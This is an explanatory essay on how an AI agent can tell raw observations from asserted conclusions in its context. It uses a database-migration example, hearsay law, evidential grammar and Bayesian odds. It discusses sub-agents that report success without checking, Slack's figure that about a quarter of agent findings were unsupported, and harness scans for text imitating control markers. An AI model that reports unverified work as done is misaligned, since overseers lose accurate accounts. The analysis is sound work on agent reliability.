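# Distinguishing asserted conclusions from raw observations in an AI agent's context

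## What an agent's context window contains

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to search files, run commands, query databases and read web pages, choosing each step based on the text that earlier steps produced. Some of that text is raw output, such as a directory listing, a temperature reading or the rows returned by a query. The rest consists of conclusions already drawn from such output, such as "the tests pass" or "the server is healthy", which may come from a person, a document or another model. Both reach the agent as text in one long document. An agent that treats them alike may repeat or act on a conclusion that nobody checked.

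### The model, the window and the loop

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. To write a reply, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply ends. Training leaves general knowledge in the model's weights (its internal numbers), but any information it has about the current task must be in the text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that deleting an exchange from the text therefore removes it from the model's past, and rewriting one of the model's old replies gives it a new memory.

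Engineers call this text the context, and the context window is the limit on its size. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines the window as the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. Anthropic lists a window of 1 million tokens for its Fable models and several others, or very roughly 750,000 English words.

What turns a model into an agent is a loop. Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the one inside Codex, the company's coding agent:

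1. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, puts together a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes either a message for the user or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and the inputs to give it.
3. If the model wrote a tool call, the harness runs it. The model itself runs nothing.
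4. The harness appends the call and its output to the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model, which continues from there.

The cycle repeats until the model writes a message for the user instead of another call. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model writes a call to print the file, and the harness runs the command and appends the file's text to the prompt, with an identifier that links it to the call. Nothing earlier changes, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. One user request can lead to hundreds of these calls.

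The model then reports that it has added the diagram. When the user writes again, the harness includes that report in the next prompt along with everything else. So from the second request onwards, the context contains both the model's account of its work and the command output that the account is, or should be, based on.

All of this has to go back to the model on every call, because the model keeps nothing between calls. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a team of agents that investigate security alerts, in which a complex investigation can take hundreds of calls and generate megabytes of output.

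### What accumulates

The context window begins with instructions. Developer messages come from whoever built the application. In Codex, one developer message specifies which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. User messages contain the user's request, but the harness also adds some of its own text as user messages, such as the current working directory.

Tool results usually come next and can take up a lot of space. Retrieved documents are another large share. In retrieval-augmented generation, the older method, software finds the stored passages most similar to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model starts writing. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* contrasts this with agents that search in several steps, using what they have found so far to choose what to look for next. Both methods fill the window with wiki pages,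 tickets and forum posts, which are all somebody's statements, some of them years old.

Agents also write notes to files outside the context window and read them back later, as Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes. One agent playing Pokémon tallied how many steps it had spent training and how many levels its Pikachu had gained. After its context was cleared, it read these notes and kept playing, but it could no longer check the tallies against the thousands of game steps behind them.

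The context window may also contain the model's earlier reasoning, which many current models write out before they answer. In a guide for developers who run its gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) recommends dropping this reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but keeping it while the model is still making tool calls. During a long task, a guess the model wrote at an early step can therefore remain in the context at later steps, between two command outputs.

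Finally, a context window can contain summaries of earlier context. Even a very large window fills up, and Anthropic's engineers report that models recall information from their context less accurately as it grows, an effect called context rot. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary so that the agent can continue working. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which the model writes the summary. In an early version of Codex, the user had to give a command to compact the context, and the model's written summary became the new input. Codex now compacts once the token count passes a threshold, and the result is an encrypted item that OpenAI calls opaque and does not intend people to read.

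Compaction removes some kinds of context more than others. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and discards tool output that the model judges redundant. The harness then re-reads up to five recently modified files, but restores only the path of any file longer than 5,000 tokens. A lighter technique, tool-result clearing, deletes old results by rule but, according to Anthropic, keeps the record that the call took place. Anthropic's engineers consider it one of the safest forms of compaction, arguing that an agent has little reason to see the raw result of a call deep in the history again.

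When part of the context window is cleared, raw output tends to go first, while the sentences the model wrote about that output stay. The context can then show that a query ran and what the model concluded from it, but not the rows the query returned. The agent can run the query again if it has a reason to, but it will get the state of the database at that later moment, which may not be the state its conclusion described.

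### Role tags

As Ye and colleagues explain, a model's input is a single continuous stream, unlike the separate speech bubbles in a chat window. Instructions, web pages, command output and the model's own past reasoning follow one another in this stream. The only built-in structure comes from role tags, which the provider's software inserts to show where each message starts and what kind of message it is.

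The tags developed piecemeal. In 2020, users of GPT-3 typed labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" by hand, because otherwise the model might continue a question with more questions. In 2022, ChatGPT turned these labels into markers that users could not edit. Developers later added tags for tool output and reasoning, each to solve an immediate engineering problem.

OpenAI's gpt-oss guide describes a message format with five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Special tokens mark the start of each message, the boundary between its header and content, and its end. If a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes a call to a weather function with the city as input. The harness runs the function and appends a message whose header contains the function's name and whose content is `{"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}`. The model then writes its answer with that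 message in its context.

The guide also ranks the roles in the order just given, from system messages at the top to tool messages at the bottom, to settle conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, similarly describes its "chain of command" as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. Neither the ranking nor the chain of command determines which of two statements is true. A user who writes "all the tables are there" has more authority than a query result over what the agent should do, but may still be wrong about the tables.

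Nor do the tags separate raw output from other people's conclusions. The tool role began as a place for the results of simple function calls and, on Ye and colleagues' account, became the channel for everything an agent receives from outside. A thermometer reading and a stranger's blog post can arrive under the same tag. (Models also misread the tags at times, which is a separate difficulty.)

### Orchestrators and sub-agents

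Many systems now divide a task among several agents. An orchestrator, or lead agent, plans the work and hands parts of it to sub-agents, each of which runs its own loop in its own context window. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a lead agent with sub-agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test of research tasks, and that multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

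A sub-agent usually sends back very little, perhaps a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens after going through tens of thousands. *Subagents in the SDK* states that, in Anthropic's software, intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the sub-agent and only its final message returns to the parent. This is deliberate, because a sub-agent can read dozens of files to answer one question. If all of them landed in the orchestrator's window, they would fill it with material the orchestrator never needs again, and delegating would have little point.

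Information is also lost when a parent agent delegates to a sub-agent. Unless it is a "fork", which copies the whole conversation, a sub-agent starts without the parent's history or tool results. The parent passes on only the text of its request, so the sub-agent has to discover any fact the parent left out.

A sub-agent's short report usually reaches the orchestrator as the output of a tool call, because the orchestrator starts sub-agents through a tool. Before the orchestrator reads the report, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates the harness's own markers or mentions permission settings, but the scan does not check whether the work was done.

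Slack's system gives a rough indication of how often such reports are unsound. Its orchestrator, the Director, puts questions to specialist agents called Experts, whose findings cite the tool calls behind them. Slack's engineers did not consider these findings robust enough on their own, so they added a Critic, a stronger model that can open any cited tool result. Over 170,000 findings, the Critic graded 15.4% as misreading the evidence or having none, and another 10.4% as poorly supported. About a quarter of the findings therefore fell short of "plausible", even though this is a working system whose Experts operate under strict guidelines. The Critic is also a model, so the true share could be higher or lower.

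### The twelve tables

One small case will serve from here on. A company is moving its records from an old database to a new one, a job known as a migration. The old database has twelve tables, a table being one named grid of records (customers, say, or invoices). The user plans to switch the old database off tonight and asks an orchestrator whether the migration covered all twelve. The orchestrator has already handed the migration itself to a sub-agent, which ran a script to copy the tables across. When the time comes to answer, its context contains these items:

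- the result of a query for the names of the tables in the new database, which lists eleven;
- the sub-agent's final message: "Migration complete";
- a page from the company wiki, which a search brought up, with the sentence "The migration script always finishes";
- a progress summary that the orchestrator wrote to its notes after the sub-agent reported and has since read back, with the line "Migration complete".

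(Had the harness compacted the context in the meantime, the summary might be there and the sub-agent's message gone.)

Three items favour "yes" and one favours "no". The "no" item is the only one that came from the new database, but it isn't decisive, because the query may have run before the script reached the twelfth table, or under an account without permission to see it. The sub-agent may have watched all twelve tables being copied. Or it may only have seen the script exit without an error, in which case "complete" could have meant eleven tables if the orchestrator's request never mentioned twelve. The script's log would help settle the question, but it stayed in the sub-agent's context window. The wiki page was written before this run.

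The orchestrator can answer yes or no, report the discrepancy, run the query again, or ask the sub-agent for the log. A wrong "no" wastes somebody's evening, but after a wrong "yes" the company could lose the only working copy of a table. Running the query again takes a few seconds. The orchestrator has to decide which of the four items should govern what it tells the user and what it does next.

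## Observations, reports and inferences

How far the orchestrator can rely on each of its four items depends partly on how the item came about. Four terms cover the possibilities:

- An observation, or primary data, is output recorded from the thing in question before anyone has judged what it shows.
- A first-hand report is a claim from a source that itself established the fact.
- A relayed report is a claim that has passed through at least one source that did not establish the fact.
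- An inference is a conclusion, drawn from observations or claims, that does not appear in them.

A claim is any statement that something is true, whether it comes from a person, a document, a program or a model. Both kinds of report are claims, and so is an inference once someone states it.

In the migration example, the query result is an observation of the new database. It lists eleven table names without interpreting that number. The orchestrator would have to infer that one table is missing by comparing the eleven names with the figure of twelve, which only the user has reported.

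"Migration complete" is harder to classify. It is a first-hand report if the sub-agent counted the tables after the copy, but an inference if the sub-agent only saw the script exit without an error. The wording would be the same in both cases. The terms describe an item's history, which the orchestrator often cannot see.

The line in the orchestrator's notes is a relayed report, because the orchestrator based it on the sub-agent's message and checked nothing itself. The wiki sentence, "The migration script always finishes", is a claim about the script in general. Its author may have watched fifty runs or copied the sentence from an older page. Either way, to conclude that tonight's tables were fully copied, the orchestrator has to infer both that this run went like earlier ones and that finishing means copying everything.

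### One text, two questions

Any text in an agent's context window is an observation of something. A fetched web page, for example, is an observation of what the page contained when the agent fetched it, but it is only a report on the matters it describes. Fetching a company's pricing page settles whether the page still lists a free plan, but fetching a page where the company calls its product secure doesn't settle whether the product is secure.

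Whether the sub-agent's message counts as an observation or a claim also depends on the question. An engineer investigating why the orchestrator gave a wrong answer would treat the message as primary data, because it shows what the orchestrator received. For the question about the tables, the message is still a claim. An orchestrator that reads it and then writes "Confirmed: migration complete" has mixed up the two questions, because it has confirmed only that the message arrived.

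The hearsay rule in American courts depends on the same distinction. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as quoted in U.S. Courts' *The Hearsay Rule*, defines hearsay as a statement that the speaker did not make while testifying at the current trial and that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". Suppose a witness testifies that a neighbour shouted to a driver, "Your brakes are broken." The neighbour's statement is hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove that the brakes were broken, but not if the lawyer offers it to prove that the driver had a warning, because then it matters only that the neighbour shouted it.

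Courts keep hearsay out unless an exception applies. *Article VIII. Hearsay* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013) reprints the drafting committee's notes, which list perception, memory and narration as the three things to consider in evaluating a witness. A lawyer can question a witness in court about all three, but can't question an absent person whose statement the witness repeats. Indiana University reproduces a separate rule for hearsay within hearsay, the legal counterpart of a relayed report. That rule requires an exception for every link in the chain.

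An agent that excluded such statements outright would lose most of what it reads. But it can borrow the habit of asking what a statement is supposed to prove before deciding what kind of evidence it is.

### Hard cases

Suppose the copying script's log ends with the word "SUCCESS". A programmer put an instruction to print that word at the end of the script, so the line is an observation that tonight's run reached that instruction. Whether it is also evidence that the tables were copied depends on the code above it. If the script compares row counts in the two databases and prints the word only when they match, the line is a first-hand report that the counts match. If the script catches errors and skips the tables that caused them, it will print "SUCCESS" even after copying only eleven tables, or none. In that case the word reflects only the programmer's expectation, formed before the run,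 that a script reaching its end would have copied everything.

A software test runs part of a program and compares the outcome with one the test's author specified in advance. "47 passed" is an observation that 47 tests ran without failing on this version of the code. The conclusion that the software works is an inference, and a weak one if no test covers the part that changed.

A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, such as spam and ordinary email. When it gives an email a spam score of 0.93, the agent observes the classifier's output. The score looks like an instrument reading, but it is still a claim about whether the email is spam. Nobody wrote down the rule that produced the score, so nobody can check the rule for mistakes. People can still measure how often emails with that score turn out to be spam, and if about 93 in every 100 do, the agent knows how far to rely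 on it.

An agent that receives a screenshot has an observation of what the screen displayed. If it instead receives another model's description of the screenshot, it has a first-hand report, which may omit details such as a small red warning in the corner. If the description adds "the upload has finished" because a progress bar looked full, that part is an inference.

Programmers save changes to code in units called commits, each with a short message such as "Fix crash on empty input". The list of changed lines is an observation, while the message is the programmer's report of what the change was for. The message also implies that the crash no longer happens, which the programmer may not have checked.

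Search snippets are usually the weakest of these. A search engine selects a few words from a page because they match the query, without checking whether they are true. The snippet is therefore a relayed report about the page's subject, and omitting the surrounding text can change its meaning. For example, a snippet might include "The migration script always finishes" but omit the next sentence, "It skips any table it cannot read." The agent can read the full text by opening the page, which takes one more call.

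### The objection that no data are raw

The definition of an observation requires output that nobody has yet judged. On one influential view in the philosophy of science, no such output exists. The objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Every record comes from an instrument or an observer, and nobody can read it as a record of anything without some theory of how that instrument or observer works.
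2. Every record uses some vocabulary, and words such as "table" or "degree" already sort the world in one way rather than another.
3. A record is good evidence only if conditions were normal when it was made, and the record alone cannot establish that they were.
4. So every record depends on judgements.
5. So an agent has no grounds for treating observations differently from claims.

Norwood Russell Hanson's *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) is the usual source for the idea that observation is theory-laden. Hanson imagined Tycho Brahe, who held that the sun moves around the earth, watching the dawn with Johannes Kepler, who held that the earth moves around the sun. Tycho sees the sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary sun. Hanson argued that the difference lies in the seeing itself, and that there is no neutral experience which each man then interprets.

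The point about normal conditions comes from Wilfrid Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Sellars described a shop assistant who calls a tie green under newly installed electric light, then sees that it is blue when a friend takes it outside. To report a colour with any authority, the assistant has to know something about which lighting shows colours properly. Even the simplest observation therefore depends on other knowledge. Similarly, the result of the orchestrator's query depends on the permissions of the account it ran under.

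Most of this argument is right, but its last step does not follow. Two texts that both depend on judgement can still differ greatly in how many judgements separate them from the state they describe, and in whether anyone can inspect those judgements. For the list of eleven, engineers decided what the database's catalogue of tables would contain, an administrator decided what each account may see, and the orchestrator decided what to ask. Anyone with access can look up these decisions, and none of them was about whether tonight's migration worked. "Migration complete" depends on the design of the script and also on the sub-agent's judgement that what it had seen meant the migration was complete. The sub-agent made that judgement once, about the very thing in question, and gave no grounds for it in its message.

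Hanson's example is compatible with this reply, because he allowed that Kepler's drawing of the dawn could match what Tycho saw, and that Tycho would recognise it. Kepler and Tycho disagree about what is moving, but they have a record to argue from. Sellars thought inquiry was rational because it is self-correcting, meaning that any claim can be questioned, though not all of them at once. The orchestrator can likewise doubt the query and check the account's permissions while relying on everything else.

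Judgements are hard to count because any step can be split into smaller ones, but a count is often unnecessary. A summary of a log involves every judgement that went into the log and at least one more, so the log is closer to the events. When two texts share no source, such as a thermometer reading and an engineer's remark about a different machine, there may be no answer as to which is closer. The closer text is also not always more accurate. For example, a reading from a stuck thermometer is less reliable than a temperature estimate from an engineer who has noticed that it is stuck.

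US rule-makers recently had trouble drawing a line of this kind for machine-generated evidence. Rule 801 covers only statements by persons, so the hearsay rule, as worded, does not apply to machine output. An early draft of a new Rule 707, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have held machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert testimony if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet that standard. The draft exempted "the output of basic scientific instruments". According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the proposal's scope raised widespread concern, and in June 2026 the responsible committee sent it back for revision and further study. Much software falls between a thermometer, which is clearly on one side of such a line, and a model's written opinion, which is clearly on the other.

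### Credibility and authority

A text is credible if an agent should believe it, and it has authority if the agent should do what it says. A text can easily have one of these properties without the other.

Suppose the orchestrator finds a notice on the database vendor's website: "Version 9 damages large tables during copying. Upgrade before you migrate." The notice is credible because the vendor is in a good position to know. But the vendor has no authority over the company's systems, so the orchestrator should tell the user about the fault rather than start an upgrade.

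Suppose the user writes, "Don't bother counting the tables, we counted them on Monday." The user has the authority to skip the count, but the message is very weak evidence about tonight's copy, because the script ran after Monday. An orchestrator that follows the instruction should still report that nobody has counted the tables since the migration.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) builds this separation into a design for personal archives that a model reads. Its example is a diarist who is considering joining a church. The archive contains the diarist's notes, messages from missionaries and passages by an AI assistant. In one passage, the assistant attributes a manipulative strategy to a missionary, but nothing in the visible conversation establishes that strategy. A system that flattened the archive into plain text could turn the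 assistant's speculation into part of the diarist's life story.

Their design gives every record one of six types: observation, quotation, feeling, interpretation, generated text or declaration. (Their "observation" is somebody's account of having observed something, called a first-hand report here.) Rules about what the system may do belong to a separate policy, which changes only when the owner signs a new version. Even a sincere diary entry that reads "I should agree" therefore cannot count as consent.

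Alpay and Alpay also prove that a digital signature cannot establish truth. Suppose the same person signs the same sentence with the same key in two possible worlds, and the sentence is true in one but the signer is mistaken in the other. A program that checks only the signature receives identical input in both worlds, so it cannot be certain of giving the right answer in both. A signature can show who vouched for a sentence and that nobody has altered it since. The design also relies on someone having labelled each record correctly at the start, which is the hard part when a single message mixes what its author saw with what they concluded.

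### How people mark the difference

English speakers can leave out how they know something, and "Migration complete" leaves it out. In some languages the grammar forbids this. Aikhenvald (2023), in *Speaking about knowledge*, writes that linguists have described evidentials, grammatical markers of where information comes from, in more than a quarter of the world's languages. Tariana, an Arawak language of north-western Brazil, has five, and its grammar requires one in every sentence. They mark information that the speaker

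- saw;
- heard, smelt, tasted or felt;
- inferred from visible traces;
- assumed from reasoning or common knowledge;
- got from somebody else.

Mamaindê, spoken in southern Amazonia, has separate markers for second-hand and third-hand reports, which is close to the line between first-hand and relayed reports.

Evidentials mark the source of a statement, and Aikhenvald insists that this has no direct connection with the statement's reliability. The reported form in Estonian suggests that the speaker will not vouch for the statement, but the one in Shipibo-Konibo, a language with four evidentials, does not. A speaker can also lie by choosing the wrong marker.

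Because the source has its own marker, listeners can challenge it separately from the content. Aikhenvald cites an exchange in Wanka Quechua in which one speaker uses the reported form to tell another, "They say you entered my house." The other asks who says so. The accuser replies that plenty of people saw it, and switches to the marker for direct evidence. An orchestrator that asked the sub-agent for its log would make the same kind of challenge.

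The boundaries between these categories shift as people gain experience with a channel. One Tariana speaker who used a telephone for the first time in 1996 described the call with the nonvisual marker, as something heard. By 2012, a man who used his mobile phone every day used the visual marker, explaining that it was as if he had seen the woman he spoke to. Older speakers who own no phone still use the reported form. People apparently stop counting a familiar instrument as a step between themselves and the event, much as engineers do with a familiar command.

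English grammar does not require writers to mark whether a statement is reported or inferred, so US intelligence agencies use a rule. ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to separate statements that convey underlying intelligence information from statements that convey assumptions or judgements. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument. A judgement is a conclusion based on the information, the analysis and the assumptions. If an argument depends on a key assumption, the analyst should state it, explain what follows if it is wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change the judgement.

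Under that standard, the sub-agent might replace its two words with this message: "The script exited without an error. I judge that it copied every table, assuming that the script stops when a copy fails. If it does not, a table may be missing, which a list of the tables in the new database would show." This is longer, but the orchestrator could see that its own list of eleven is directly relevant to the assumption.

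ICD 203's distinction differs slightly from the four definitions. Its "underlying information" can include an informant's story, so a relayed report may count as information as long as the analyst did not add it. To account for this, a separate standard has analysts describe the quality of their sources, including each source's access, motives and possible bias.

Human memory has no equivalent of the Tariana markers or the directive. The psychologists Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay started from this fact when they set out the source-monitoring framework in 1993. Johnson and Mitchell's *Source Monitoring* explains that a memory does not usually come with a label identifying it as something seen, heard, dreamt or imagined. People work out the origin from the memory's features. Rich visual detail suggests that they saw the event, while traces of mental effort suggest that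 they imagined it. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and who may conclude that it was on the radio.

People mostly make these judgements quickly and without deliberation, but they sometimes check more carefully, particularly when a mistake would have serious consequences. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, a person vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that day.

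Reality monitoring is the framework's term for the special case of telling one's own thoughts from things one has perceived. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted this task for six language models in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. People often fail at it in a way that resembles the sub-agent's possible mistake. In experiments from the 1970s, people heard the sentence "The man dropped the delicate glass pitcher on the floor." Many later remembered hearing that the man broke it, which was a reasonable inference but not something they had heard.

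## How much weight a reported claim deserves

An agent can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a report should change its mind. The rule combines two estimates: how likely the claim was before the report arrived, and how much more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

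### Bayes' rule and the twelve tables

Write P(C | E) for the probability of a claim C given the evidence E. From the definition of conditional probability,

P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) / P(E).

The same formula holds for the opposite claim, not-C. Dividing the first by the second removes P(E), which is usually hard to estimate:

P(C | E) / P(not-C | E) = [P(C) / P(not-C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not-C)].

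The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence, called the posterior odds. The first bracket is the odds before seeing it, called the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio.

In the migration example, suppose that 70% of such migrations copy every table, which gives prior odds of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. Suppose also that the sub-agent reports "Migration complete" after 95% of complete migrations and 30% of incomplete ones, because it sometimes sees only that the script exited without an error. (These figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of about 7.4, so the probability that all twelve tables are there rises from 0.70 to 0.88.

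The sub-agent's 30% rate of reporting success after failed runs matters more here than its 95% rate after successful ones. Raising the 95% to 100% would lift the probability that the run succeeded only from 0.88 to 0.89, while cutting the 30% to 5% would lift it to 0.98. If the sub-agent reported success after every run, its report would leave the probability at 0.7, the same as before the report. An agent judging a report should therefore ask how often the source would have sent the same report if the claim were false.

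The second piece of evidence is the query that listed eleven tables. If a table is missing, the query might list eleven 90% of the time. If all twelve are there, it might still list eleven 1% of the time, perhaps because the account cannot see one of them. The result is therefore 90 times as likely if a table is missing. Dividing the earlier odds of 7.4 by 90 gives odds of about 0.08 that all twelve are there, which is also a probability of about 0.08. Considering the query before the message gives the same answer.

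The wiki sentence and the orchestrator's own note change nothing. Somebody wrote the wiki page before tonight's run, so it would contain that sentence whether or not the run worked, and at most it affects the prior. The orchestrator would have written its note after receiving the message in either case. (Combining reports that may share an origin needs more care, and the next section deals with it.)

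Multiplying the ratios assumes that, once the true state of the database is fixed, errors in the query and the message are independent. The answer also depends heavily on the 1%. Suppose that in one of every five complete migrations, the query runs before the script reaches the last table. Eleven names would then be only 4.5 times as likely if a table is missing as if the migration is complete, and the probability of a complete migration would be 0.62 instead of 0.08. The orchestrator would learn more by comparing the time of the query with the time the script finished than by thinking further about how trustworthy the sub-agent is.

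### When one trust score is enough

It would be convenient to give each source a single number, its reliability r, and apply it to everything the source reports. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, work out when this is correct. In their model, a source gives the right answer with probability r. When it is wrong, it gives a particular wrong answer with probability ν, which can differ from one wrong answer to another. The likelihood ratio for the reported answer against some alternative is then

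r / (1 − r) × 1 / ν,

where ν is the chance that the source, if wrong, would give this answer when the alternative is the truth. A single score works if the source spreads its errors evenly, because ν is then the same for every answer.

Their example is the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, with a calculator that reports 137. If the calculator is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 100 wrong answers, its report favours 137 over 127 by 900 to 1. If half of its errors are instead exactly ten too high (ν = 0.5), the report favours 137 by only 18 to 1. An agent whose own working favoured 127 by 50 to 1 should change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second, although the calculator is 90% reliable in both.

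A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so ν is 1 and the ratio is r/(1 − r). Even then, a single score is misleading if the source errs more in one direction, and it gives too much credit to sources that mostly report success. The sub-agent in the migration example is right about 95% of complete migrations and 70% of incomplete ones, which averages to 87.5% at the assumed prior. Using 0.875 as r would give a ratio of 7 instead of 3.2, and a probability of 0.94 instead of 0.88.

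The agent's own prior opinion does not appear anywhere in the likelihood ratio. An agent that finds a report more convincing because it already half believed the claim is counting its prior twice. (The models that Kawada and Kellis tested made a different mistake and gave their own prior too little weight.)

### Decay through relays

A relayed report also depends on everyone who passed it on. Take a yes-or-no claim from a source with reliability r, and let q be a relay's fidelity, the chance that it passes the claim on unchanged rather than reversed. After one relay, the claim is right if it began right and survived, or began wrong and the relay reversed it:

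r₁ = rq + (1 − r)(1 − q).

Rearranging gives 2r₁ − 1 = (2r − 1)(2q − 1). Each relay therefore multiplies the claim's margin over a coin toss by 2q − 1, and after n relays

rₙ = ½ + ½(2r − 1)(2q − 1)ⁿ.

With r = 0.95 and q = 0.9, the figures are as follows. The last column starts from the migration example's prior of 0.7.

| Relays | Reliability | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
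| 0 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 6.1 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 2.7 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.74 |

The formula assumes that every relay has the same fidelity, that relays err independently, that each is as likely to turn a true claim false as a false one true, and that none of them checks the claim. A relay that ran its own query would become a first-hand source, and later relays would be counted from there. When a claim has many possible wrong answers, as a row count does, a second error rarely restores the correct value. Reliability then falls roughly as rqⁿ, to 0.69 after three relays.

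Equal error in both directions is probably the least realistic assumption, since someone summarising a long report can more easily omit a problem than invent one. Suppose that each of three relays turns "incomplete" into "complete" 10% of the time and never does the reverse. The likelihood ratio of the sub-agent's "complete" then falls from 3.2 to about 2.0. An "incomplete" that gets through keeps its original ratio, 14 to 1 against a full migration, however many relays it passes. An agent should therefore take bad news very seriously when it comes through a chain that tends to omit it.

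In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume asked why ancient history is still credible after so many copies if every retelling weakens a report. He answered that nearly all the later links are printers and copyists, whose fidelity is well known. The formula supports him as long as they copy exactly. At a fidelity of 0.999, a report with an initial reliability of 0.95 still has a reliability of 0.87 after a hundred copies, slightly better than after one relay at 0.9. The same reasoning applies to an agent that forwards a log file, but not to one that paraphrases it.

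### Trusting an unknown source

These calculations need a value for r, but an agent often has no record of how reliable a source has been. The source may be a stranger on a forum, or a sub-agent that started a minute ago. Philosophers have argued for nearly three centuries about how much a listener should trust such a source.

Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that testimony deserves belief only because experience has shown that witnesses are usually right. A listener should therefore learn how often reports of a given kind prove true, and give a report less weight when witnesses disagree, have an interest in the outcome, or hesitate. Hume also thought listeners should weigh a report against how improbable the event is, much as Bayes' rule combines evidence with a prior probability.

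Thomas Reid disagreed in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He held that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. If belief in testimony came from experience, he argued, it would be weakest in children and grow with age, but children believe almost everything and learn caution later, through experience.

In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady argues against Hume's view that experience justifies our trust in testimony. If "experience" means what one listener has checked in person, it covers far too few reports to support a general conclusion. If it means the experience of humanity, the listener knows of it mainly through testimony, so the argument is circular. Coady also imagines Martians whose reports bear no relation to the facts, and argues that a visitor could never work out what their words meant. A shared language therefore requires reports to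 be true reasonably often.

A Humean agent that receives a message from an unknown sub-agent would check how reliable similar sources have been. Slack's figures provide such a record, since its Critic judged that about a quarter of the Experts' findings fell short of plausible. Without such a record, the agent would give the message a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the probability of a complete migration would stay near 0.7. An agent following Reid or Coady would accept the message unless it had a reason to doubt it. If it treated the unknown source as 90% reliable, the probability would rise to 0.95.

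Once the query result arrives, the two agents' probabilities fall to 0.03 and 0.19 respectively, so both should conclude that a table is probably missing. Their disagreement matters most when the context contains no other evidence on the question.

Hume's side has the better case when the messages come from other models. Reid thought that nature had matched people's trust to people's honesty, but nothing guarantees that an orchestrator's trust matches a sub-agent's honesty, so somebody would have to measure how well they match. Coady's Martian example doesn't help Reid's side either, because models learned their vocabulary from human text, and "complete" would keep its meaning even if every sub-agent used it wrongly.

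But an agent can't follow Hume completely, because nearly everything a language model knows, including what a database is and how to read a query result, came from text that people wrote. It has no earlier experience against which to test that text, so Coady's charge of circularity is even harder to answer for a model than for a person. Elizabeth Fricker's "Against Gullibility" (1994) suggests a workable middle position, in which a listener need not justify testimony in general but should assess whether this speaker is competent and sincere on this occasion. The orchestrator can therefore rely on its general knowledge of databases, but should ask how the sub-agent knows that the migration is complete.

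### Whether primary data always win

An agent could avoid making these estimates by always believing the observation when it conflicts with a claim. This policy is provably right when the person making the claim worked only from data that the agent also has and can fully interpret. Given those data, that person was just as likely to make the claim whether it was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim adds no evidence. For example, an agent that has read and understood a log can ignore someone else's summary of it.

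The general policy covers far more than this. It is safe only if four conditions hold, and each can fail: the observation is accurate, it covers the whole question, the agent reads it correctly, and the claim doesn't rest on better evidence that the agent lacks.

A raw reading from a noisy instrument can be less reliable than a reported claim. Suppose a server room has a leak one day in a thousand, and its leak sensor goes off on 99% of days with a leak and 2% of days without one. When the sensor goes off, the chance of a leak is only about 5%. If an engineer standing in the room reports that the floor is dry, the agent should believe the engineer.

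Partial data are probably the more common problem for agents, because a query returns only the data its account can access when it runs. In the version of the migration example where the query might have run too early, the probability that the migration was complete was 0.62. The observation suggested that a table was missing, but the prior and the sub-agent's message together outweighed it.

The agent may also be unable to interpret raw data reliably. Suppose it receives an X-ray and a radiologist's report of no fracture, but thinks it can see one. If the agent reads such images correctly 60% of the time and the radiologist 95% of the time, their likelihood ratios are 1.5 and 19, so the evidence favours the radiologist by about 13 to 1, provided their mistakes are independent. The scan is primary data, but the agent's reading of it is an inference, and a weaker one than the radiologist's.

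Finally, the claim may rest on more data than the agent can see. Suppose the sub-agent compared the row counts of all twelve tables in both databases, and would report completion after 98% of complete migrations but only one in a thousand incomplete ones. Its message then has a likelihood ratio of 980, and the probability of a complete migration is 0.96 even after a query result that favors an incomplete migration by 90 to 1. If the same message, "Migration complete", came from the sub-agent that only saw the script exit, the probability would be 0.08.

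A recent observation that covers the question and that the agent can read easily usually has a much higher likelihood ratio than an unexplained claim, so the agent should follow the observation by default unless it finds a specific reason not to.

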